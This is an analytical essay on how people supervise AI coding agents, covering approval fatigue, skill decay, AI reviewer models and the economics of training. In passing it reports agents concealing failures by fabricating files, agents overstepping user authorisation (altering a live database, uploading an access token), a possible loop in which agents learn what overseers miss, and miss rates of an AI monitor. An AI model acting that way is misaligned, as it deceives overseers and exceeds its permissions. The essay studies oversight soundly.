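The argument starts with overload, because someone using an agent has to judge its actions while also getting a job done. To judge a change to the €60 rule properly, the engineer would have to follow the agent's plan, the files it read, the commands it ran and the reasons it gave, and the agent produces all this faster than he can read it. The simulator experiments on complacency showed that people miss failures when they have other tasks to do. Those experiments didn't involve language models, but there is little reason to expect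 people to have more attention to spare when supervising one.

People can also develop *approval fatigue*, in which they see so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of its permission requests.

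That figure doesn't show that they have stopped paying attention, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also accept 98% of requests if 98% were harmless. To demonstrate fatigue, researchers would need to show that people approve things they would have refused when fresh, or at least spend less time on equally complicated requests as a session goes on. Anthropic reports neither. Mitchell and colleagues mostly cite vendors and users who describe the experience, including one who found that the approval process made the work "stultifying". Approval fatigue is plausible and many people recognise it, but these sources don't establish how many errors people miss because of it.

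Evidence from pilots and accountants supports the third link, fading skill, but there is no comparable evidence yet on engineers who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions, but this is very weak evidence on whether an engineer can still recognise a bad change to an approval rule.

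Their slogan also conflates supervising an agent with delegating work to it. An engineer who hands his coding to an agent loses practice whether or not he supervises it, so it would be more accurate to blame the delegation. Careful supervision might even slow the loss of skill, as Casner and colleagues inferred from airline pilots who kept their minds on the flight.

The last link is the most worrying and the most speculative. Developers train language models partly on human feedback, and they often judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. Suppose one version of an agent presents its change to the €60 rule with a confident two-line summary, while another lists three uncertainties. A tired engineer approves the first in ten seconds and sends the second back with questions. If the vendor counts approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries, which make later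 changes easier to approve without thinking. An agent might also learn which failures its overseers are unlikely to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. They cite evidence for parts of it, but nobody they cite has observed all of it. In one study, people preferred and trusted models that flattered them more, and in another, agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. But a vendor can also train on what happens after approval, such as whether tests fail or a developer reverses the change a week later. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI developers increasingly rely on feedback from other AI systems. They see this as a further loss of human correction, though it also means that careless human approvals would do less damage.

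### How developers supervise agents in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu asked 17 developers in July and August 2025 how they kept control of their agents. Most used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft.

Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another kept a file of instructions about the codebase, though some left the default settings unchanged. Developers also drafted plans with the agent and broke jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned from experience not to leave an agent unsupervised, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently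 in another part.

Once the agent was running, the developers rarely watched it. If it went wrong, correcting it midway often didn't work, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. This approach suits small jobs that finish quickly and don't affect the live system until somebody merges the result. It would be risky with an agent that makes payments as it goes, because stopping it would do little good by the time someone looked.

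Afterwards, the developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the result. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit".

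That developer was paying attention but may not have known enough Go to recognise a mistake. Knowing less about an agent's work can therefore weaken supervision even when the supervisor isn't tired. Another developer found that even changing a font size took a long time in code an agent had written.

Other developers kept stricter habits when they expected to be held responsible for the code. One read and approved every line of any change to a larger system, because colleagues would rely on this person's exact knowledge of it when making decisions. A developer building a quick prototype was happy to let the agent "run wild". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and for a prototype they are surely right. But they didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Their participants gave agents fairly small tasks, and most worked at one company, so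 we can't tell from the interviews how common these habits are.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who similarly emphasise planning. They also hand some of the supervision to other agents and make their instructions reusable. One developer had Claude write plans and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, criticise them until the two agreed. That can expose gaps in a plan, but both agents might accept the same misreading of what the developer wanted.

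Supervising an agent through plans and limits takes less knowledge of the code than reviewing does. The engineer can forbid the agent to pay a claim twice even if he doesn't know which function sends the payment. But he has to know that double payments are a danger, and an engineer who has never seen the system fail will probably prohibit fewer things.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, rather than interviews, which can only show what developers say they do. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that end when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted), compared with 5% for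 people who had used it about ten times.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but now do so by letting them work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder puts it less favourably, saying that experienced users allow more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The figures fit both descriptions. Some interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. The records don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Anyone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is also unusually keen, and might have given the agent more freedom from the start.

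Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other firms had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. The figures are uncertain because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic couldn't see every check its customers made. If the pattern is real, people supervise agents less closely on complex tasks, where it would be harder to reconstruct what the agent did.

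### When worse supervision does less harm

Suppose an agent asks the engineer to approve 200 actions a week, and 2% of them, or four, are harmful. If he catches 80% of those, an average of 0.8 a week get through. A year later he is tired of the requests and out of practice with the system, and he catches only 40%, so an average of 2.4 a week get through, three times as many as before.

The agent may also have improved during that year. If only 0.5% of its requests are now harmful, it makes one harmful request a week, and he misses an average of 0.6 a week. He catches half the share of harmful requests that he did at the start, yet fewer get through. These numbers are invented, but the number of missed errors falls whenever the agent's rate of harmful requests shrinks by a larger factor than the reviewer's miss rate grows. Here, his miss rate tripled from 20% to 60%, while the agent's rate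 fell to a quarter of what it was.

So even good evidence that people are supervising less well wouldn't prove that agents are doing more damage, and a fall in incidents wouldn't prove that the supervision works. If the engineer had stayed as sharp as before, only 0.2 harmful actions a week would get through, but the firm can't detect that difference from its records.

Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. The engineer misses 40 harmful actions per 50-week year at first and 30 later. Suppose each costs €1,000 to fix, except that once a year the agent asks to do something that would destroy the payment records, at a cost of €500,000. Suppose also that the better agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes but is just as likely to make this one. At first the engineer has a 20% chance of missing it, which adds an expected €100,000 to about €40,000 of ordinary damage. Later he has a 60% chance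 of missing it, and the expected total rises from about €140,000 to about €330,000. With the other numbers unchanged, a severe error costing only about €26,000 would cancel out the benefit of the better agent.

If the severe error also became four times rarer, the expected damage would fall. The effect of better agents therefore depends largely on whether they make fewer dangerous mistakes as well as fewer common ones. Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour includes an attempt to alter the structure or contents of a live database and the upload of an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. These examples show that serious errors happen, but not whether they are becoming rarer.

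The engineer might also find severe errors easier to catch, since a request to delete all payment records is hard to overlook, though the deletion could be one line in a long script. Mitchell and colleagues expect automation to leave people least prepared for rare events. If they are right, his catch rate for severe errors could be well below 40%.

### Whether people will need to supervise so closely

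Perhaps people will adapt to agents, as they learned what to trust in search engines and autocomplete. If so, the present difficulties are temporary, and firms shouldn't redesign everything around them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. People are clearly adapting in some ways. Developers plan more carefully, and Claude Code's users change how they supervise. But a change in habits isn't necessarily an improvement, since people who get 200 requests a week might adapt by no longer reading them.

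Better tools might help people see what an agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that a better interface won't help someone who has been approving requests for six hours or doesn't know the subject. A small trial of *Vibe-GUIDE* gives some support to their caution. Its graph of the project left developers with similar comprehension scores, more mental work and less trust in the agent. Less trust could make people check more carefully, but it could also lead them to reject good work.

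The best-supported objection is that AI can do much of the supervising. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model approves or blocks potentially risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. An employee had refused these actions at the time or someone had flagged them later, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

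Even so, a 17% miss rate is much better than the tired engineer's 60%. Anthropic also designed the second model to avoid a weakness of human reviewers. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something dangerous. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often relied on their agents' explanations.

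Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Auto mode's quick first check missed only 6.6% of unauthorised actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but more unauthorised actions got through.

People and AI reviewers could do better together. If the AI reviewer caught 83% of the agent's harmful requests and the engineer caught 40% of the rest, about one harmful action would get through every ten weeks. That is probably optimistic, because the requests that get past the AI reviewer may be the hardest to spot. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the AI reviewer had recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, an engineer who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite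 the project's history. He knows what he meant even if he no longer understands the code, so it is useful to let him judge whether he agreed to an action.

An agent can also ask before it acts. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, and no agent asked Sumner about the limit for file names during the port of Bun.

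Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect better-aligned agents to make human supervision unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that some failures come from users who want conflicting things. An employee may want her agent to get a claim through quickly, while the finance department wants it to flag anything doubtful. Someone has to decide which of them the agent should obey, however well it behaves.

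### What might help overseers

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies but don't test them. They divide responsibility for these remedies between the developers who build agents and the organisations that use them, and expect several to be necessary at once. One advantage of breaks, audits and changes of task is that they don't rely on people noticing their own tiredness.

One remedy is to make people think before they approve a change. The engineer might have to write down how he would change the €60 rule before he sees the agent's version, or say what evidence would change his mind. Green cites studies in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice when they had to make a preliminary decision first. Those studies concerned predictions, however, and an engineer who first had to work out a complicated change could end up doing much of the work himself. Early evidence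 also suggests that people dislike systems that discourage overreliance.

If every request came with friction, people would probably just click through it, so firms would do better to save it for the actions that matter most. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions it examined were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the engineer's 200 requests would include one or two, and he could give each half an hour. But some harm builds up through actions that look reversible, such as a change to a payment rule.

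Firms can also plant errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners see. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Planted errors would also let the firm measure the reviewer's catch rate, which it can't learn from its ordinary records.

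This measurement has weaknesses. Twenty planted errors spread over four weeks would outnumber the agent's real ones by five to one, so the engineer might become more alert than usual. That would help the firm, but the test would then overstate how well he supervises without it. He may also learn to spot the kinds of faults his colleagues plant and still miss the ones they haven't thought of. Somebody has to remove every planted fault he misses before it reaches the live system. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to decide on promotions, people will work to improve their scores, which may not be the same as supervising well.

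Rotation is meant to prevent fatigue, and regular work without AI is meant to preserve skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest combining them by moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The laboratory work on complacency supports periodically giving people back part of the task, but the airline pilots showed no benefit from rehearsing instrument faults. Rotating engineers between systems could make oversight worse, because an engineer who supervises a different system every month may stay alert but never learn any of them well enough to recognise an unusual mistake. Alternating between assisted and unassisted work on the expense system avoids that problem.

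None of this will help much if the firm rewards the engineer for approving quickly. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and to ensure that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it. An engineer who has to finish the €60 rule by Friday does benefit, because approving the agent's work meets the deadline.

Green would start earlier, by deciding whether to use the system at all. He wants government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before they adopt it. A firm could apply the first requirement to an agent by running a trial with planted errors before giving the agent access to the expense system. If reviewers caught only 40% of the errors, the firm would, by Green's reasoning, improve the agent or restrict it. For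 instance, it could block the agent from deleting payment records, which would protect them even if the engineer approved everything.

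## Whether firms have reason to preserve skill and understanding

The engineer may want to keep understanding the expense system, but his employer largely decides whether he has the time. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied ten junior and ten senior software engineers and concluded that company policy limits how they divide work with agents more than their own preferences do. Whether he gets that time therefore depends largely on what the firm gains from having people who understand its software and what it has to pay for them.

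### Braverman on conception and execution

Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers gain by separating the conception of work from its execution. A craftsman decides how to make a part and then makes it. Once managers have studied his methods, they can plan the job themselves and hand out the steps as instructions. This saves money, because the employer pays skilled wages only for the parts of the job that need skill. It also gives managers control, because a worker who alone knows how to do a job can decide how fast to do it.

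Some history supports him. The historian David Noble described two ways engineers could automate machine tools after the Second World War. They could record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back, or have programmers in an office write the instructions. Industry mostly chose office programming, and Noble argued that managers liked it partly because it took control away from the shop floor. The machines still needed machinists who could step in when a program was wrong.

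Other research found that demand for skill rose in some periods. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz concluded that early factories replaced artisans with less skilled workers, but that new manufacturing technology raised the demand for educated workers from the early twentieth century. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003) studied American jobs from 1960 to 1998 and found that computer use was associated with less routine work and more problem-solving and communication, even within the same occupations. More recent research suggests that the effect on wages and employment depends on which tasks are automated. Occupations that lost their easier tasks tended to have higher wages and fewer workers afterwards, while the opposite tended to be true of those that lost their expert tasks.

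So Braverman was wrong if he meant that capitalism steadily lowers the skill of work as a whole. He may still have been right about particular trades, because the machinists who lost their craft were usually not the people who became programmers.

Agents fit Braverman's theory in one respect, since a firm that uses them for coding no longer has to pay an engineer's wage for that work. But Braverman expected managers to acquire the knowledge that workers lost. At AccComp, an accounting firm, managers didn't acquire the knowledge the accountants lost, which remained only in the software. If using an agent leaves both engineers and their managers unable to explain why a rule in the software exists, the firm pays less for labour but has no more control than before.

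### How skill runs down

In a simple model, an engineer's skill starts at 100 and decays by 10% each period, while practice restores up to 10 points, in proportion to the share of the work he does himself. If he does all of it, he regains the 10 points he loses and his skill stays at 100. If he delegates 80% of his tasks, practice restores only 2 points per period. His skill falls to 92 after one period and to about 67 after five. In the long run it approaches 20, where the 10% loss equals the 2 points he regains.

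The firm gets the full saving in the first period, when the engineer has lost only 8 points, so a manager who reviews the arrangement then will find him cheaper per task and nearly as good as before. Recovery is slow because he closes only a tenth of the remaining gap each period. If he went back to doing all his own work after the fifth period, he would need 12 more periods to get above 90.

These rates are invented, and people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The example still shows that a firm can delegate some of a worker's tasks and leave him the rest for practice. The worker's long-run skill equals the percentage of the work he keeps, so if he needs a skill level of 60 to supervise the agent properly, the firm can delegate 40% of his tasks indefinitely.

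It might also be right to let his skill fall to 20. Keeping him in practice costs money, and if the failures he would prevent cost less than that, nobody gains from making the firm pay for the practice.

### When the firm gains and everyone together loses

Suppose delegating saves the firm 10 a year but raises the expected cost of failures by 14. Counting everyone affected, that is a net loss of 4. But if the firm bears only 6 of the 14, it gains 4. The other 8 falls on people such as employees who wait months for their money and suppliers who have to chase unpaid invoices. Better information wouldn't change the firm's decision, because the firm has already calculated its own gain correctly.

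The delay causes a separate problem. At 8% interest, a cost of 14 that arrives in five years is equivalent to about 9.5 today, so even a firm that bore the whole cost could sensibly accept a saving of 10 now. That choice is less sensible if the manager who gets credit for the saving expects to have left by the time the cost arrives. The firm may also never estimate the loss, because nothing visibly goes wrong for years, as at AccComp.

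Firms do have selfish reasons to keep some understanding of their software. A firm that can't run its own systems without a particular agent has little bargaining power when the vendor raises the price, and it can't easily judge whether a rival product is better. A bank that loses customers after every outage also bears far more of the harm from its failures than the firm in the example. We should therefore expect firms to differ, and to take the least care when the people harmed can't switch to another product, such as employees who have to use the expense system their employer bought.

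### Who pays for a beginner

The economist Gary Becker identified a further problem with training. If a firm pays to teach someone skills that other employers also want, a rival can hire her afterwards and benefit without having paid. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that professional firms got round this by having beginners earn money for the firm while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which paid for her training before she was experienced enough to leave. If AI reviews the contracts, that work no longer covers the cost of training her.

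Becker's point applies less to knowledge of a firm's own software. No rival will pay extra for someone who knows why the firm's expense system exempts contractors, so the firm can teach an engineer that without making him more attractive to other employers. Firms therefore have a better reason to preserve understanding of their own systems than to preserve general skill in diagnosing faults, though they lose both if an engineer leaves.

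Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the bargain between a senior and an apprentice. The apprentice has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so in return for training she works for less than her output is worth. The senior passes on knowledge slowly, because an apprentice who has learned everything can leave. AI raises the skill a beginner needs before she has anything to offer, since she must do better than the AI alone. It may also make fully trained people more productive.

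Garicano and Rayo's main result is that training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ratio of ceiling to floor exceeds *e*, the mathematical constant of about 2.718. Below *e*, training gets shorter because the senior has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could end it altogether. The 2025 version of the paper measures the floor by what AI produces alone, while a later version uses the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI.

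A simplified version, based on their 2017 model of traditional apprenticeship, shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a graduate produces 100 a year, the interest rate is 10%, teaching costs nothing and the apprentice gets no wage. The senior teaches her some of the knowledge at once and the rest gradually. She will stay only if finishing is worth at least as much to her as leaving now, which limits how slowly the senior can teach her. At the slowest pace that keeps her, her output grows at the interest rate. Growth and interest cancel out, so in today's money each year of training earns the senior the same amount, her annual output at the start.

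A higher starting level makes each year more valuable but leaves fewer years before she reaches 100. The best compromise is to start at 100 divided by *e*, or about 37, and train for ten years, which brings in about 368. The following table shows what AI does to this:

| Floor set by AI | Graduate's output | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.0 | 10 | 368 |
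| 60 | 100 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 306 |
| 90 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 95 |
| 60 | 130 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 464 |
| 60 | 200 | 3.3 | 10 | 736 |

A floor of 20 makes no difference, because the apprentice would have started above it. With a floor of 90, the firm may earn too little from her to make hiring her worth the trouble. Training can become more profitable even when the ratio is below *e*. For example, with a floor of 60 and a graduate who produces 130, the firm makes more than it did before AI.

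In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this a race between the two effects. To find out which is ahead, a firm would have to compare what a highly trained person produces with AI against what AI produces alone. The port of Bun suggests that an expert programmer may be able to do a great deal with AI. But AI alone can also do more than it used to, and nobody knows what the agents would have produced without Sumner.

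The effect on novices also depends on the kind of AI a firm buys. In Garicano (2025), *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, a set of slides on related economic models, AI that only assists people helps novices most, because they do the work and ask it about the hard parts. Basic AI that works by itself competes with novices and benefits the best experts. If that is right, replacing coding assistants with agents should make a firm less willing to take on beginners, even if both use the same AI model.

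### When beginners learn from worse teachers

A profession can lose expertise even if every beginner still finds a job, according to a model in Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). The model is about tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people can't fully write down. In the model, everyone works first as a novice and then as an expert, and a novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked beside.

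If there are twelve experts and twelve novices, and each expert's work requires four novices, the best three experts take all twelve. If machines then do more of the routine work, so that each expert needs only three novices, the three who are no longer needed go to the fourth-best expert, who can now produce something too. Output rises immediately, but a quarter of the novices learn from a worse teacher and will pass on what they learned to the next generation.

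In Ide's model, the number of novices each expert takes on also determines how fast skill grows in the long run. Expert skill comes to follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest. With an exponent of 3, for example, skill grows by about 59% a generation when each expert takes on four novices and by about 44% when each takes on three.

Novices would be willing to pay to keep their places with the best experts, because those places raise their later earnings. But they have no savings, and no bank will accept future know-how as security for a loan. The most they can offer is to work for free, and the best experts already have more offers of free work than places to fill.

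The loss doesn't occur if AI frees enough of the best experts' time for them to run more projects and take on more novices in total. Growth also speeds up if the technology creates new tasks that require people. Ide thinks the early evidence looks more like displacement, but admits there is little direct evidence on whether technology has changed whom young workers learn from.

Ide cites good evidence that working near colleagues matters for software engineers' development. Emanuel and colleagues (2026) studied engineers at a large American firm during office closures and a later return to the office. Young engineers who worked alongside experienced colleagues in person got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to poach them, as Becker would have predicted, which gives firms a reason not to train young engineers.

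The model's weakest assumption, when applied to software, is that know-how spreads only from one person to those working beside them. Variants of the model also let people develop skill by themselves, but an AI assistant might spread the best workers' habits to everyone. This seems to have happened to some extent with the customer-support workers who used an AI assistant. If agents did the same for engineers, it would matter less whom a beginner worked beside.

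### Knowledge shared between firms

Engineers also depend on knowledge that no single firm owns. An engineer who fixes a rare bug benefits mainly because his own system works again. If he explains the fix on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, thousands of others may benefit, but he gains very little.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and the second is useless without the first. People who make an effort to learn mostly learn about their own situation, but they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI gives them good advice about their situation, so they make less effort and this shared knowledge shrinks. No one takes that loss into account, because each person's contribution is tiny.

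The shared stock also goes out of date as the world changes. If *X* is the stock now, next period's stock *X′* follows from

1/*X′* = 1/(*X* + *ce*) + *s*

where *e* here stands for the effort each person makes, *c* for how well the community pools the results and *s* for how fast the world changes. A larger *c* raises next period's stock and a larger *s* lowers it.

Knowledge can disappear altogether if people cut their effort sharply enough when the return on learning falls. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the return reduces effort by about 4%. When the stock of knowledge is already small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter and lowers the return on effort by about 30%. If the elasticity is 2, people then make half as much effort as before. Effort falls more slowly than the need for it, so the stock stops shrinking and recovers. If the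 elasticity is 6, effort falls to an eighth, which soon isn't enough to maintain the remaining knowledge, and it disappears.

If the elasticity is below 4, better AI lowers the stock of knowledge but doesn't create a trap in which a community loses all of it. If the elasticity is above 4, a community that starts with little knowledge loses it all, and every other community does too once AI passes a certain accuracy. In both cases, people are better off with moderately accurate AI than with very accurate AI.

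MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, lists conditions that protect against collapse in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). Professions with compulsory training lose some knowledge but not all of it, because people can't cut their effort very far. Good forums, open repositories and professional networks help too, since they spread what each person learns. AI that produces new knowledge would also help, though the stock of knowledge would still shrink unless that effect was very strong.

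Critics suspect that the phrase "knowledge collapse" overstates what the model shows. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) argues that catastrophe is not guaranteed and calls for research to measure how much people actually reduce their effort. It cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. The decline fits the model, but the lost posts may mostly have been routine questions already answered many times on the site.

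Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical cohorts that never overlap, and thinks that adding overlapping generations would change its conclusions about stability. The objection is reasonable, because real firms have senior staff who can keep teaching. But Ide's model does include overlapping generations and still produces a loss, though in the form of slower growth.

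For software, a bigger problem is the model's assumption that AI contributes no general knowledge. Coding agents can supply extensive knowledge of programming languages and popular libraries. Acemoglu and colleagues get similar results when AI adds some general knowledge of its own, except that the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. The model applies better to knowledge of why a particular system was built the way it was. An agent can't supply those reasons if nobody recorded them, and an engineer who writes them down mostly helps whoever has the job next.

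### Young workers and volunteer mentors

If agents make beginners less valuable, firms should be hiring fewer of them. Garicano summarises American research that suggests they are. Payroll and vacancy data showed that entry-level roles in jobs exposed to AI, such as junior coding, declined sharply after 2022, while older workers gained. At firms that adopted generative AI, junior employment fell, mainly because the firms hired fewer people, and they promoted more of their existing staff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who carried out the payroll research, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They also found no widespread displacement of workers.

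The cause of the slowdown in junior hiring is disputed. Silicon Continent reports that unemployment among new American graduates had risen by 30% since the pandemic, compared with 18% for all workers, but describes such figures as the weakest type of correlation. Many firms hired too many people in 2021 and then cut back. Such firms would also stop taking on beginners before dismissing experienced staff, so either AI or over-hiring could explain the slowdown. Young people did worse in jobs more exposed to AI, which is stronger evidence that AI played a part, but technology firms employ many people in such jobs and also did much of the over-hiring.

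The figures also don't measure what the remaining beginners learn. A firm might hire half as many beginners and teach them better. Or, as Ide suggests, some graduates may be going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked at AI and mentoring in Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software with volunteer mentors. Some of the newcomers later become mentors. The researchers went through the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and found 15 discussions about AI, then interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. Three of the six researchers work for Google, which runs the programme.

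Mentors could no longer judge what newcomers understood from the work they submitted. One chose an applicant whose proposal looked right but who didn't know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an answer written by AI. Mentors therefore spent more of their time checking and less teaching. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't cope with the extra work.

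This is like the bargain that Garicano and Rayo describe, except that nobody bills for the work. A newcomer's contribution partly made up for the time the mentor spent. Now that anyone can produce 5,000 lines of code in an afternoon, a contribution may take more of the mentor's time than it is worth. AI did help with some of the mentors' own work, and one said they would have struggled to manage the time three or four years earlier. The evidence is one-sided, because Xing and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers, and people with complaints are more likely to post on a mailing list.

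### What might change the calculation

If failures fall mostly on other people, making the firm pay for more of them will change its decision only if its share comes to exceed what it saves by delegating. In the example, the firm bears 6 of the 14 and saves 10, so it would stop delegating only if it had to bear more than 10, or about 71%. A law that raised its share from 43% to 60% would compensate some victims but leave its decision unchanged.

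Liability would also be hard to apply. An employee who is paid the wrong amount can show that the firm owes her money, but she can't easily show that an engineer with more practice would have prevented the error. She may not need to show this if the firm has to pay whatever the cause. The firm can then work out whether skilled engineers are cheaper than compensation. It might decide that better tests are cheaper than either, which would protect her just as well without preserving anyone's skill. And if a single failure could bankrupt the firm, liability deters it much less, because the firm can't pay more than it has.

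Audits could shorten the delay. An auditor who asked two engineers each year to explain a payment rule and trace a planted fault would detect a loss of understanding long before a failure revealed it. AccComp's managers could have done this cheaply at any time in seven years. The mentors' experience suggests how to run such an audit. Mentors found it almost impossible to enforce some organisations' rules about whether AI wrote the code. Other organisations required contributors to understand their code, and mentors could check that by asking them to explain it. Xing and colleagues point out that this conversation also teaches the contributor. It has to take place in person or on a call, since a written answer may come from an agent.

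But the audit has to have consequences. A firm that gains 4 by letting understanding decline won't spend money to preserve it just because an auditor has confirmed the decline. Large customers could make a good audit result a condition of buying, and insurers could charge lower premiums to firms that get one. Either would give the firm a reason to preserve understanding before anything went wrong.

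Acemoglu and colleagues propose a more drastic step, limiting how accurate AI advice may be. The Stone Center's summary describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild shared knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. This follows from the model, but it would be a strange policy for software, where less accurate agents also introduce more faults into systems that people rely on. Nobody knows the best level of accuracy either. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling of knowledge always makes people better off, so supporting public forums and documentation is a much safer policy.

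Helping firms pay for training addresses their fear that rivals will poach the trainees. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent, which also suggests that competing firms could share the cost. Rayo mentions grants, loans and agreements that trainees will work for lower pay for a period after training. He prefers to improve education so that graduates start work able to do more than AI can do alone, but universities would have to keep raising the level they teach to as AI improves.

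These schemes pay for skills that many employers want. Governments and rival firms have little reason to pay for an engineer to learn why his employer's expense system exempts contractors, so his employer will have to give him the time to learn it.
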